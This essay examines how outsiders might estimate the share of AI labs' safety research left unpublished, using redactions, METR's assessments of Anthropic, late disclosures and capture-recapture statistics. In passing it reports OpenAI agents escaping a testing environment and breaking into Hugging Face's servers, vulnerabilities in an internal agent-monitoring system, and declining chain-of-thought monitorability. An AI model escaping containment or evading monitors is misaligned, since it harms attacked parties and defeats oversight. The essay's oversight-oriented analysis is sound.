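Other measures can give very different results for the same document. Suppose the example lab writes a risk report of 100 pages and 40,000 words, based on 25 findings. Before publication it removes 12 passages from nine of the pages, 1,200 words in all, and eight of the findings disappear with them. An assessor who has read both versions picks the ten findings that best support the report's conclusion, and six of those are among the missing eight. (All numbers for this lab are illustrative.)

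| Measure | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted passages | 12 | The length and importance of each passage |
| Pages with a redaction | 9 of 100 (9%) | Whether the lab removed one word or the whole page |
| Redacted words | 1,200 of 40,000 (3%) | Short passages that matter a lot |
| Redacted findings | 8 of 25 (32%) | Findings that the lab never put in the report |
| Redacted findings among the most informative | 6 of 10 (60%) | All the less important findings |

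Outsiders can count the redacted passages and pages themselves, and can estimate the number of redacted words if the lab blacks out text without changing the layout. They need an assessor for the two measures based on findings, which are more relevant to estimating the unpublished share. Measures based on length are especially misleading for long documents. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has 186 pages, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Ten short redactions on separate pages would affect about 5 percent of its pages and well under 1 percent of its words, but could still remove the number on which the main conclusion depends.

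All five measures also miss research that a lab leaves out of the document from the start. In its updated review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR noted no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on, although the risk report relied heavily on internal research whose details are not public. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out those details. Someone who counted only redactions could therefore conclude that Anthropic had withheld nothing. Mowshowitz's fairly favourable opinion of the August report was similarly conditional on Anthropic not "silently omitting the worst of it".

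California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish certain safety documents, but lets them make redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A company that redacts a document must describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Outsiders should therefore learn what kind of information is missing, though not necessarily how much. The rule covers only documents that a company publishes to comply with the law, so it doesn't apply to an assessor's own report or to a study that the company never put in the document.

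### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed public example of an assessor working under redaction rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of 2.5 full-time METR staff did the work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, or about 28 person-weeks. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

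*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which includes measurements from different stages of training, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access exceeded METR's expectations, but Anthropic could decline individual requests.

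METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. Without that right, METR might not have been able to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the most informative evidence.

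METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the withheld evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (better methods, as opposed to more computing power) and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Counting the rows of such a table is a poor measure of how much is missing, because an entry for "bottlenecks" could stand for one chart or a dozen studies. METR warned that some of the redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing sensitive information.

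The public evidence leaves a lot of doubt about how much AI progress has sped up. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's index of general ability, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

Readers have even less evidence about what is causing the current acceleration. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI automation explains most of it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, so even a colleague of the assessors had to take this conclusion largely on trust.

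### Why "a majority" is not the unpublished share

METR's "majority" is a fraction of its evidence on the speed of AI development, not of Anthropic's safety research. A lab would record much of that evidence, such as training measurements and data on computing power, even if it did no safety research.

METR also chose this evidence because it was informative, so it isn't a random sample. Suppose a lab has 200 internal results, an assessor relies on 20 of them, and the lab redacts 12 of the 20, or 60 percent. If the lab has published 170 of the other 180 results, 22 of the 200, or 11 percent, are unpublished. The assessor's statement would be the same if the lab had published only ten of the other 180, which would leave 91 percent unpublished.

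The true figure for Anthropic could be higher or lower than "a majority". Anthropic had an unusually strong reason to redact details of how it speeds up its research, because the details most useful to an assessor are probably also the most useful to a competitor. That suggests it withholds less of its ordinary safety research. But many ordinary studies stay internal because nobody writes them up, and an assessment of research speed would not include them.

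The 212 benchmark scores that METR received before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 seem a better basis for a calculation because they can be counted. A reader could match them by name and test settings with the scores in the public system card and calculate the fraction missing. If 80 of them appeared in the card (an invented number), 62 percent would be unpublished. But a score from a routine test is not a study, and many benchmarks measure general ability instead of safety. Anthropic may also have run other tests whose scores it did not give METR.

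### What assessors found by comparing versions

Comparing the private and public versions of a document can show how much a redaction matters, which counting redactions cannot. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

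The public wording was accurate, but readers could not tell whether the figure was 1.2 or 1.97. The difference matters because, as Cotra explains, Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for dramatic acceleration at a doubling of the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Counting redactions would give a missing estimate like this the same weight as a missing project name.

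An assessor can also check whether a lab's summaries are accurate. In its original review of the February report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in its staff survey as a negative answer. METR also criticised the survey's small sample and its wording. It concluded that the evidence in the report did not adequately support the claim of very low risk, although it agreed with the claim because of other evidence, including its own tests. An outsider who reads only a summary can't find a mistake like the miscounted answer, which is a good reason to label summarised research "partly described" rather than "published".

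Assessors sometimes uncover facts about a lab's safety work that are missing from its public documents. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks on an exercise inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. That system is probably part of the internal setup that OpenAI mentioned but did not describe in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has since said that it patched the vulnerabilities that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

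Some terms of access let a lab remove material without leaving a visible trace. For example, METR's findings on Mythos 5.1 appeared in Anthropic's own system card. According to METR's summary of the evaluation (2026), METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. If Anthropic had asked METR to drop a sentence, readers of the card would see no sign of it. Anyone who uses an assessor's report to count withheld findings should first check whether the lab could edit the text, whether it had to mark its deletions and whether the assessor was free to mention them.

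### Whether readers can rely on the assessor

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the company doesn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power or training. The company's solution is to give evaluators deep access and have them share their evidence and conclusions.

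Anthropic told METR that its redactions for the November assessment were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made a similar argument on X and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The argument is fairly strong for details of how Anthropic speeds up its research, because a rival could copy them. It is much weaker for a single number that gives only the size of the effect. Anthropic seems to have partly accepted this distinction, since METR was able to publish the figure of 1.97.

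METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Its judgment was especially important because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the team was not unanimous about the main conclusion. Other experts might have interpreted the same evidence differently.

METR also depends on labs for access. It took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of the company's models for the work, but it acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. These disclosures make METR more credible but don't let anyone else check the evidence.

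An assessor can make redactions easier to trust by judging them directly. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without the redactions, and METR found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. In November 2026, METR recorded Anthropic's reason for redacting but did not endorse it, which is weaker support.

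Another option is to show the full evidence to someone with legal authority to see it. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the redacted material. Congress could then read the evidence without competitors seeing it, provided that Congress kept it confidential.

Outside assessors' access to AI labs is still growing. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees now have workspace, company equipment and internal tools at Anthropic. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require some redactions. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. They also matter for measuring the unpublished share of safety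 research, since a second assessor with the same access and counting rules should get a similar number.

### How an assessor could publish a share

An assessor can already describe withheld material without revealing it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and a single sentence at the start assured readers that, except where the report noted otherwise, no further redacted information from any of the four was important to its conclusions. An assessor could publish an unpublished share in much the same way:

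1. Agree with the lab on a unit, a definition of safety research and a cut-off date, and on the assessor's right to publish the resulting percentage.
2. Obtain the lab's internal list of safety projects finished in the year, and check it against interviews and records of computing use, because a lab could leave projects off the list.
3. Draw a random sample from the list and search for a full public account of each project.
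4. Publish the share and its margin of error, but not the names of the projects.

Let M be the number of projects on the list, n the number in the sample and p the share of the sample that is unpublished. The 95 percent margin of error is then about:

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n × (M − n)/(M − 1)]

The second fraction shrinks the margin of error as the sample approaches the whole list. An assessor checks 40 of the example lab's 100 finished safety projects and finds that 25 are unpublished. The estimate is 63 percent, give or take 12 points, and the true share is 60 percent. Checking all 100 would remove the sampling error, but not mistakes in the list or in the search for publications.

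The assessor can also improve an outsider's floor for the unpublished share by identifying results that would be counted twice. The outsider knows of nine unpublished results from the example lab's system cards, and the lab's risk report has eight redacted findings. The assessor, who can see behind the redactions, confirms that five of the eight findings are among the nine results, which leaves 12 distinct unpublished results. If each result would fill a paper, the floor is 12/72, or 17 percent. Counting all 17 would give 17/77, or 22 percent, which is too high for a floor because the true share is 20 percent of papers.

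A competitor would learn almost nothing about how to build a better model from a single percentage for all safety research, so Anthropic's stated reason for its November redactions would hardly apply. A breakdown by topic could reveal more, such as that the example lab has finished ten projects on detecting deception and published none of them. To reveal less, the assessor could merge small topics into larger groups and round the shares to the nearest five percentage points.

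A lab may still refuse because the number would make it look secretive, or may change its mind partway through. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check might have tested Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6 percent of its research computing in one week of July. METR was free to disclose the cancellation, and any agreement to measure the unpublished share should give the assessor the same right.

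## Tracking results that come out later

Some unpublished research later becomes public, such as when a lab releases a paper a year late, a judge unseals an exhibit, or a former employee describes a project. An outsider who finds out when the lab did the work can then revise the estimate for that year.

Dating the work is the harder part. Court exhibits and internal memos are usually dated. If a lab used a technique in a released model, the work is at least as old as the model. Former staff tend to remember dates only roughly, so the outsider should record a range.

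A late result affects two numbers. Suppose a lab finished a study in 2023 and published it in 2025. The study was unpublished at the end of 2023, so it raises the lower bound on the unpublished share, u, for that date. Its publication also lowers u for the lab's 2023 work as of the end of 2025.

### Four cases

In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had an unreleased tool for detecting text written by ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024) summarises the report, which relied on insiders and internal documents. OpenAI had discussed the project for about two years, and the tool had been ready for about one. OpenAI confirmed the work on 4 August in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). The update described the method as highly accurate, even against local changes such as paraphrasing,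 but easy to defeat by translating the text or having another model reword it. OpenAI's research also suggested that the tool could stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language.

The disclosure delay measured from these reports would be one to two years, but part of the work had come out much earlier. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, described the scheme in November 2022 in a public lecture, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. A language model chooses each word, or piece of a word, partly at random. The scheme replaces the random choice with one that depends on a secret key. The choices still look random to a reader, but they raise a score that anyone with the key can calculate from the text. An OpenAI engineer had already built a working prototype, which needed only a few hundred words or word pieces to give a reasonable signal. Aaronson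 had been working on AI safety for five months, so the delay for the prototype was probably five months at most.

Aaronson also told the audience that the watermark would survive small edits, such as a few deleted words or reordered sentences, but not rewording by another AI. The concern about second-language writers seems to have come out later, in 2024. Even then, OpenAI gave no error rates for the watermark, so the work was still "partly described" under the rules used for system cards. The project therefore has a short delay for the idea and its main weakness, a longer one for the concern about second-language writers, and a delay with no end date for the full results.

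OpenAI also used rule-based rewards before publishing the technique, which trains models to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Researchers write simple rules, such as that a refusal should contain a brief apology and no judgemental language. A language model checks each answer against the rules, and the results become part of the reward in training. OpenAI presented the technique in July 2024, in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, and disclosed that it had used such rewards since the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023. This suggests a delay of 16 months.

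However, OpenAI had outlined an earlier version when it launched GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a GPT-4 classifier that graded answers against a written rubric and supplied an extra reward. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) added a way to combine many small judgements into one score, experiments in which the technique matched the safety of training on human feedback, and code and sample data. The outline was therefore published without delay, and an account that others could build on followed 16 months later. OpenAI may have run some of the experiments after March 2023, in which case their delay was shorter.

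The third case began when a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long text about its character and values, soon after Anthropic released the model in late November 2025. Weiss had first noticed the model producing fragments of the text, according to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character*. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025) reported on 2 December that Amanda Askell of Anthropic had confirmed that the document was real and that the company had trained Claude on it. Anthropic published the official text on 21 January 2026 as *Claude’s Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026). Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, wrote that it was more than ten times as long as the model's published system prompt, the instructions it receives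 before a conversation.

The leak came about a week after the model's launch, and the official version about two months after. The true delays are longer, because Anthropic wrote the document and trained on it before the launch. The constitution describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, but it is not a study of how well training on such a document works. An outsider should probably treat it as a partial description of a training method and keep looking for the experiments.

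The fourth result came out through litigation. New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta over sexual material and propositions that reached children on its platforms. On 16 February 2026, Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reported internal test results connected with the case. People outside Meta could not have run the tests because the product was unreleased, and Meta had an obvious reason not to publicize the results.

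| Work | When the lab did it | First public appearance | Fuller account | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text watermark | Prototype in 2022, tool ready by about August 2023 | November 2022 | August 2024, without error rates | Lecture, then press report and company post |
| OpenAI's rule-based rewards | In use by March 2023 | March 2023 | July 2024 | Technical report, then company post and paper |
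| Anthropic's training document for Claude | By November 2025 | About a week after launch | January 2026 | Extraction from the model, then company publication |
| Meta's tests of an unreleased product | Before mid-February 2026 | February 2026 | Court exhibits | Litigation |

Four cases are far too few to estimate a typical delay, but they show that the delay depends on whether it is measured to the first mention or to the full account. Revisions to the unpublished share should use the date of the full account, because research that has only been mentioned is still unpublished.

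### Incidents and product decisions

Late disclosures often mix research with other material, and an outsider has to separate the two before counting. For example, the reporting on OpenAI's watermark included a survey that OpenAI ran in April 2023. Willison (2024) quotes the *Journal*'s report that nearly 30 percent of ChatGPT users would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't. The survey results became public 16 months late, but they are market research for a product decision, so including them would inflate the count of late safety results.

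The New Mexico case also produced documents of both kinds. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, a January 2026 news report from LexisNexis, describes internal messages in a court filing. According to the filing, Mark Zuckerberg approved giving minors access to chatbot companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. The approval is a product decision. The warning is evidence that staff knew of a risk, though they may not have studied it. The tests that Axios reported are closer to research, unless they were routine.

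Incidents also need to be counted separately from research about them. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack is not a research result, even if it taught people a lot about safety. An internal study of why the agents did it would be a research result if the definition of safety research includes investigations. METR's public report on the attack, from late August, is research by an outside group, so it doesn't add to OpenAI's published output.

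### Estimating how many results are still to come

Once the outsider has a clean list of late results, the next problem is that it is incomplete. Let F(t) be the share of the results that will ever come out that have done so after a time t. If D results have appeared by then, the estimated number that will eventually appear is:

D / F(t)

For a whole year's research, the simplest method is to measure t from the end of that year and count only results still unpublished then. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to estimate how many cases of a disease have occurred when some are reported late.

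The example lab finished 100 projects in the year and had published results from 40 of them by the end of it. (All numbers for this lab are illustrative.) Over the following year, full accounts of ten more projects come out. If half of late disclosures appear within one year (F = 0.5), there will eventually be 10/0.5 = 20 of them, so another ten should still appear. The unpublished share of projects, u, falls from 60 percent at the end of the first year to 50 percent a year later and eventually to 40 percent. Projects are a better unit than papers here because writing up a project that had left only slides and code creates a new paper, which would increase the total number of papers as well as the number published.

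The estimate of 20 is imprecise. Even if F is exactly 0.5, chance makes ten disclosures compatible with about 13 to 32 eventual ones, at 95 percent confidence. This assumes that each result comes out independently, which is optimistic because one lawsuit can release several at once. An error in F would also change the estimate, which would be 14 if F were 0.7 and 33 if it were 0.3. The correction is nearly useless soon after the cut-off date, when F is small. If F is 0.05 after a month, each additional result raises the estimate by 20.

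The usual way to find F(t) is to look at older research. Suppose the example lab did a lot of safety work eight years ago, and 40 results from that work came out after that year ended. If 20 of them came out within the next year, F is 0.5 after one year. This estimate misses results that take longer than eight years to come out, so the true F is a little lower and the true number of eventual disclosures is a little higher.

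Including recent years provides more data but can make the estimate of F, the share of eventual disclosures that appear within a year, much too high, because slow disclosures from those years haven't happened yet. Suppose a lab eventually makes 20 disclosures from each year's work, of which ten appear within one year, 15 within two and 18 within three. An outsider looks at three years of work that ended one, two and three years ago. They find 10 + 15 + 18 = 43 disclosures, of which 30 came out within a year, so F seems to be 0.7 instead of 0.5. Using 0.7, the outsider would predict only 14 disclosures from the latest year instead of 20. Estimating F only from years old enough for slow disclosures to have appeared avoids this error.

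F also differs between channels. Suppose nine of the example lab's ten results came out as late papers and one as a court exhibit. A late paper may need only a few months of writing and approval, while a court exhibit can take years to become public. With F at 0.6 for papers and 0.2 for exhibits, the estimate is 9/0.6 + 1/0.2 = 15 + 5 = 20. The total is the same as before, but a quarter of it now depends on a single exhibit, and the estimate would have been 15 if that exhibit had stayed sealed for another month.

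### Results that never come out

The correction only covers results that will eventually come out. Of the example lab's 60 unpublished projects at the end of the year, 40 will stay internal for good. If 400 stayed internal instead, the outsider would see the same ten results after a year and make the same estimate of 20, but the lab's unpublished share at the end of the year would have been 91 percent (420 of 460 projects) instead of 60 percent.

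To get from disclosures to all the unpublished work, the outsider would need one more number. Let q be the share of the unpublished projects that will ever come out. The number of projects unpublished at the cut-off date is then:

D / (q × F(t))

At the example lab q is one third, and 10/(⅓ × 0.5) gives the correct 60. But outsiders can't measure q by watching disclosures, however long they wait, because a project that never comes out has no disclosure date. They would need a complete list of the lab's projects, like the FDA's list of drug trials. With that list, they would need the correction only to predict how much more will come out.

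### Why recent years look different

Recent years can look more closed or more open than they will later, depending on what the outsider counts. Suppose the example lab does exactly the same amount of research every year and publishes it at the same pace. This is how one year's work looks as time passes:

| Years since the end of the year | Late projects seen | u today, if T is 100 projects | Floor for u at the end of the year |
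|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% | 0% |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 15 | 45% | 27% |
| 3 | 18 | 42% | 31% |
| Eventually | 20 | 40% | 33% |

The third column gives the share of a fixed total that is still unpublished. An outsider who calculated this for the last four years' work would get 42 percent for the oldest year and 60 percent for the newest, and might wrongly conclude that the lab is becoming more secretive. The last column gives the floor, K/(P + K), where K is the number of late projects seen so far and P stays at 40. The floor is 31 percent for the oldest year and zero for the newest, which wrongly suggests that the lab is becoming more open.

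The simplest remedy is to compare years at the same age, for example by counting only what had come out by one year after each year ended. That gives 50 percent in the third column for every year and 20 percent in the last column. But it gives no figure for the most recent year. Dividing the late results by F(t) does give one, with all the uncertainty described above.

### Which results surface

The results that come out later are a biased sample of those that a lab withheld. Journalists look for stories that readers will care about, such as one about a tool that could catch students cheating. Lawyers look for evidence relevant to their case. The New Mexico case was about harm to children. The copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft was about the effect of AI on journalism, so the records unsealed in September 2026 included staff warnings that the companies' products could replace news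 publishers, as Katz (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’*. Those warnings are not safety research under most definitions. Lawyers in a copyright case would have little reason to seek studies of how models hide their intentions, even if a lab had many of them.

Labs choose which results to publish. OpenAI had good reason to write up rule-based rewards, which worked, saved money on human raters and were already in its products. A technique that failed after three months would have given it no product to explain and no improvement to announce. Minor engineering improvements are also unlikely to be published, even though, as *On closed-door AI safety research* points out, many of them together can add up to real progress. The leak from Claude was selective in a different way, since a user can extract only text that a lab has trained into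 a model, which would not include an unflattering slide deck.

At the example lab, suppose 20 of the 60 unpublished projects were embarrassing, clearly successful or relevant to a lawsuit, and the other 40 were dull or had failed. Fifteen of the first group eventually come out, but only five of the second. Someone who studied only those 20 disclosures would find that three quarters were from the first group, which made up just one third of the unpublished projects. They would be wrong to conclude that labs mostly hide scandals, or that their unpublished research is unusually good.

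Late disclosures are more useful as proof that particular work existed than as a guide to what remains unpublished. An outsider can use them to raise the lower bound of an estimate, after removing any results already known from system cards.

### Changing channels

F(t) is based on past disclosures, so it is reliable only if research keeps coming out in the same ways. Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo on some papers would lower F in the first months but might hardly affect it after two years. OpenAI's alignment blog should raise F, because short notes take less time than papers. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports that, according to a former OpenAI policy researcher, getting approval to publish had become harder over several years, which would lower F. The essay also suggests that a lab might hold back safety research until the public cares more about safety and would give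 the lab more credit. That is speculative, but it would produce a burst of old results that no F based on earlier years could predict.

Some results also spread without becoming public. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". Researchers at a rival lab may therefore know about a finding years before it is made public, or even if it never is.

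Laws and lawsuits can create new ways for unpublished results to come out. In October 2026, OpenAI updated *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) to announce that it was extending its work on marking AI-generated content to text in the European Union, to comply with the EU's AI Act. More details of its work on text may follow. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. If the case continues, it could bring out internal research on containing and monitoring agents, but it is much less likely to bring out research on other topics.

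Unpublished results can also come out through staff, though a dispute at OpenAI may have made this less likely. On 1 October 2026 the company announced that it had parted ways with three employees. It told CBS News that they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Sinkewicz, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the three worked on safety and that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026).

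The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, dispute this. According to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it had fired him for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three wrote that they did not believe they had exceeded their job mandates in dealing with outsiders. Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The IT department had failed to remove Wang's access to an executive's inbox, and Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email there and reported it within minutes. OpenAI maintained that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

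The three also warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If they are right, fewer results may reach the public through OpenAI's staff, and assessors may learn less from the people they interview. But the warning comes from one side of a dispute, and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it has not abandoned its safety commitment. Telling an assessor something is also different from publishing it, so even if staff spoke to assessors much less, this might have little effect on what the public can read. And people who leave a company sometimes disclose more than those who stay.

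The letter itself discloses that Korbak had worked on finding the root cause of a drop in chain-of-thought monitorability in "Astra-class models", meaning that it had become harder to detect misbehaviour by reading the models' written reasoning. An outsider can add that investigation to the list of known internal work, date it to 2026 or slightly earlier, and search for a published account.

If OpenAI's disclosures do fall in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the company has less unpublished research or its staff have become more cautious. An outsider could allow for this by using a range for F. At the example lab, 10 results after a year would imply 20 eventual disclosures if F were still 0.5, but 40 if F had dropped to 0.25.

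## Combining the methods into one estimate

The table lists what each method gives an outsider who studies the example lab. (All numbers for this lab are illustrative.)

| Method | Output | Unit | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting publications | A count: 60 | Papers | Missed papers make u too high; papers led by outsiders make it too low |
| Safety headcount | A ratio: u is 25% with 100 staff and 81% with 400, at 0.8 papers each | Papers | Counting staff who do no research makes u too high; a low output rate makes it too low |
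| Job postings and organisation charts | A list of topics: one research team with no publications | Teams | Renamed teams cause false alarms; one paper can hide a team's other work |
| System cards | A count that sets a floor: nine unpublished results | Results | Short cards make the floor too low; routine tests make it too high |
| Redactions | A count: eight withheld findings, five of them also in the cards | Findings | Work left out of the report makes the count too low; duplicates make it too high |
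| Later disclosures | A count: ten results in the first year | Projects | Too low, especially for recent years |

These counts overlap and use different units, so an outsider can't simply add them. The first step in combining them is to choose one unit and one cut-off date. Here the unit is the paper, with each unpublished result counted as one paper, and the cut-off date is the end of the year.

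### The floor

The outsider found nine unpublished results in the lab's system cards and ten in later disclosures. Four are on both lists, so 9 + 10 − 4 = 15 different results are known. All 15 were still unpublished at the end of the year, when the lab had 60 published papers. The unpublished share, u, is therefore at least 15/(60 + 15), or 20 percent.

The floor depends heavily on the cut-off date. A year later, the lab has published full accounts of the ten late results, so only five of the 15 remain unpublished and the floor drops to 5/75, or 7 percent. If an assessor confirms the three redacted findings that aren't in the cards, and none of them is among the later disclosures either, the year-end floor rises to 18/78, or 23 percent.

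The lab's true share of papers is also 20 percent, but this is a coincidence. Among unpublished projects, it counts only the 15 that ended in an internal paper, while some of the 15 known results probably come from the 45 that left only slides, code and chat threads. If each of the 60 unpublished projects counts as one paper, the true share is 60/120, or 50 percent, which is the figure to compare with the estimates below.

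### A range of scenarios

The headcount method gives 81 percent under its highest assumptions, so the outsider could report a range of 20 to 81 percent. The unpublished share is 20 percent if the lab has no unpublished results beyond the 15 already known, and 81 percent if it has 400 full-time safety researchers who each finish 0.8 papers a year.

A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95 percent of repeated samples. The range here isn't based on a random sample, so we can't say how likely it is to contain the true share. The upper end would be too low if AI tools had doubled the output rate to 1.6, because the same 400 staff would then give a share of 91 percent. The lower end could also be wrong, for instance if some of the 15 results were routine tests.

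The midpoint is also arbitrary, because it depends on which scenarios are included. It is about 50 percent, which happens to be right for this lab, but adding the scenario with the doubled output rate would move it to 55 percent without any new evidence.

### Estimating the results on neither list

The overlap between the two lists gives some idea of how many results both missed. This method is called capture–recapture, and it is the same calculation used to estimate how many published papers two searches had missed. *The Petersen-Estimator (and much more) for Two-Sample Capture-Recapture Studies* (Schwarz, 2025) gives an example from a small Norwegian lake. Researchers caught 109 trout, clipped a fin on each and put them back. They later caught 177 trout, of which 57 had a clipped fin. Since 57/177 of the second catch had been in the first, about the same fraction of all the trout in the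 lake should have been in the first catch too, so the lake held about 109 × 177/57 = 338 trout.

The basic formula is usually named after Petersen, a fisheries scientist of the 1890s. In *Who captures the marks for the Petersen estimator?*, Goudie and Goudie (2007) examine the claim that Petersen never used the formula and trace its modern use to the early twentieth century. Laplace had used a similar method in the eighteenth century to estimate the population of France from birth registers.

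At the example lab, four of the ten later disclosures were already in the system cards. If the cards include the same fraction of all the lab's unpublished results, and H is the total number of those results, then:

9/H = 4/10, so H = 9 × 10/4 = 22.5

This formula tends to give too high a number when the overlap is small, and it fails completely when there is no overlap, because it then divides by zero. D. G. Chapman published a correction in *Some properties of the hypergeometric distribution with applications to zoological sample censuses* (1951). It adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one at the end:

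H = (10 × 11/5) − 1 = 21

With 60 published papers, u is 21/81, or about 26 percent. The estimate implies that six results are missing from both lists.

Chance alone makes this estimate fairly uncertain. The usual variance formula gives 22, so the standard error is about 4.7 results. The method Schwarz uses for confidence intervals gives 14 to 33 results. Since 15 are already known, the lower limit rises to 15, and u is between 20 and 35 percent. Even this is optimistic, because the example has four matches and the common advice is to have more than seven. As Schwarz warns, the interval also covers only sampling error and doesn't allow for failed assumptions, which are the larger problem here.

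### Searches for missing studies

Medical researchers use capture–recapture to check for studies missing from their reviews. In *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996) searched one diabetes journal for randomised trials, once through the Medline database and once by hand. They estimated a total of 160 articles, of which the two searches together had missed only two, with a 95 percent interval of zero to six.

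Poorolajal, Haghdoost and colleagues (2010), in *Capture-recapture method for assessing publication bias*, found 34 studies of hepatitis B vaccine through databases, reference lists and personal contacts. Only half came from more than one source. Their preferred statistical model estimated that five more studies were missing, but two of the eight models they tried estimated an infinite number. The choice of model also changed the estimate in a review described in *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics*, where one model estimated 82 missing articles and another 127.

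The task is even harder at an AI lab because some of its work leaves nothing for an outsider to find. Every article in the diabetes journal was in print, so a careful reader could have found it.

### Linked lists

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a result in a system card is no more likely to be published later than one that isn't. This is doubtful, because a lab will tend to cite its most important results in a card, and those are also the results most worth writing up. If so, the lists overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate is too low.

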